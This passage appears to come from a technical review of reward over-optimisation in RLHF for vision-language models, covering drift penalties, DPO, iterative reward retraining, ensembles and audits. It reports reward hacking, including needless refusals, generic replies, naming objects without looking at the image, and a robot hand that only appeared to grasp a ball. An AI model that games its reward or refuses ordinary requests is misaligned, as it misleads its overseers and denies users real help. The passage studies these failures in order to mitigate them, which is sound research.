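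Word matching cannot check what an answer says about an object, so an answer that puts a knife on the wrong side of the table still gets credit for "knife". Yao and colleagues found that policies could earn this credit by naming objects without engaging with the image. Their instructions for a stricter checker include the example of a standard refusal with an added statement that the image contains knives.

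A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged how many of the trained policies' answers showed reward hacking, such as needless refusals or generic replies. The table gives the rates on 320 clear-cut requests.

| Policy size | Refusal only | With reference words | With reference words and image list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
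| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger policies hacked the reward less, and reference words helped at every size. Adding the image list slightly raised the hacking rate in all four comparisons. Each increase amounts to only 7 to 11 answers, so none is convincing alone, but they all go in the same direction.

The judge also compared each policy with its supervised starting model on a 10-point scale. With the refusal-only reward, average quality fell by 0.98 points for the smallest policy and 0.64 for the largest. With reference words, average quality rose at every size, although 26 percent of the largest policy's answers got worse.

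Yao and colleagues also report that hacking was often more common among answers whose reward had risen during training than among all answers. They conclude that training creates new failures. This comparison is weaker evidence than the fall in quality, because the first group leaves out good answers that training did not change.

On questions about charts, they replaced the word list with Qwen3-VL-235B's judgement of whether the answer's claims matched the image. The hacking rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. They conclude that image checks help only if the checker is reliable. That is plausible, but the task changed along with the checker. The same model also provided the training reward and judged the final answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's mistakes would have looked successful.

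### The drift penalty

The penalty in the PPO objective discourages the policy from moving far from its starting model. If training could optimise that objective perfectly, the result would be

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{init}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In the motorcycle example, a penalty strength $\beta$ of 2 would raise the share of accurate answers from 60 to 70 percent, and a $\beta$ of 0.5 would raise it to 78 percent. At 0.1, the share would fall to 7 percent, because most answers would be over-scored ones. The reward keeps rising as the penalty gets weaker, so a developer needs some other measure of accuracy to find the best setting.

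Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not give a better gold score for the same amount of drift, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty also holds back real improvements. Yao and colleagues list a penalty coefficient of 0.04 for their main runs, but hacking still occurred.

DPO can also over-optimise, although it has a similar limit on drift and no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the kind of curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. A correction for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

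A softer version of best-of-N picks among the candidates at random but favours those with higher scores. In tests by Khattar and colleagues, this raised safe completion at N = 75 from 47.8 to 52.2 percent when the simulated arm responded too strongly. With noisy object positions, the gain was only about one percentage point. The best degree of softness depended on the type of error.

### Fresh comparisons on the policy's new answers

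Answers that the reward model scores too highly may be rare in the original comparisons, but optimisation makes them common. People who compare the policy's newest answers will see many more of them, and a reward model retrained on those comparisons can learn to score them lower. Li, Fan and colleagues' retraining on a policy's own errors reduced hallucination in the captions it selected, which suggests that this works for images.

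Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for text models. If developers split the same total drift $d$ into $k$ rounds and retrain the reward model between rounds, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$$

where $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ measures how quickly over-optimisation sets in. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This is a calculation that assumes each round behaves like the first, not an experiment. Four rounds of comparisons on the scale of LLaVA-RLHF's would cost $12,000 at the same price, plus the cost of retraining and the wait for annotators. That is expensive for a small research group but cheap for a large developer.

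### Lower rewards where an ensemble disagrees

A developer can also train several reward models and subtract a multiple of their disagreement from the average score. Suppose an accurate answer averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an over-scored one averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 1.8 and 1.6, so the accurate answer now ranks higher. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that ensembles reduce overoptimisation in text models.

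*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that ensembles are impractical because a good reward model costs about as much to train as a language model, and most organisations train only one for each domain. Several small scoring layers on one shared model would be much cheaper but more likely to share errors, and the penalty cannot correct shared errors. The penalty can also lower the scores of accurate answers about unusual images, where the ensemble's members disagree because they were trained on little similar data.

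Khattar and colleagues allowed only movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 to 161 as the pool grew from N = 5 to N = 75, because a larger pool contained more unsafe movements that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe.

### Human audits of high-scoring answers

In an audit, people check the optimised answers against the images. Audits are most efficient when they focus on winning answers. In the motorcycle example, about 11 of 20 best-of-16 winners would be over-scored, compared with about one of 20 ordinary answers. Checking 20 answers would take less than three hours at eight minutes each, which is roughly how long the MM-RLHF annotators spent on one long question.

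Some failures are obvious. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes a text model that, when asked to name a company that gives back to the community, kept repeating phrases like "ensure quality". The reward model scored this answer 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9. False claims about images are harder to spot, and optimisation may favour the ones that people miss. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. Auditors therefore need the full-resolution image and enough time to check each claim, and should not know the answers' scores.

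An audit should also include the policy's answers to the same questions before optimisation, and count errors by type as well as in total. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on a visual reward and found that overall task success rose while one kind of failure became more common. A vision-language policy could similarly make fewer errors about objects but more about numbers or text, which would look like progress if only a single hallucination rate were reported.
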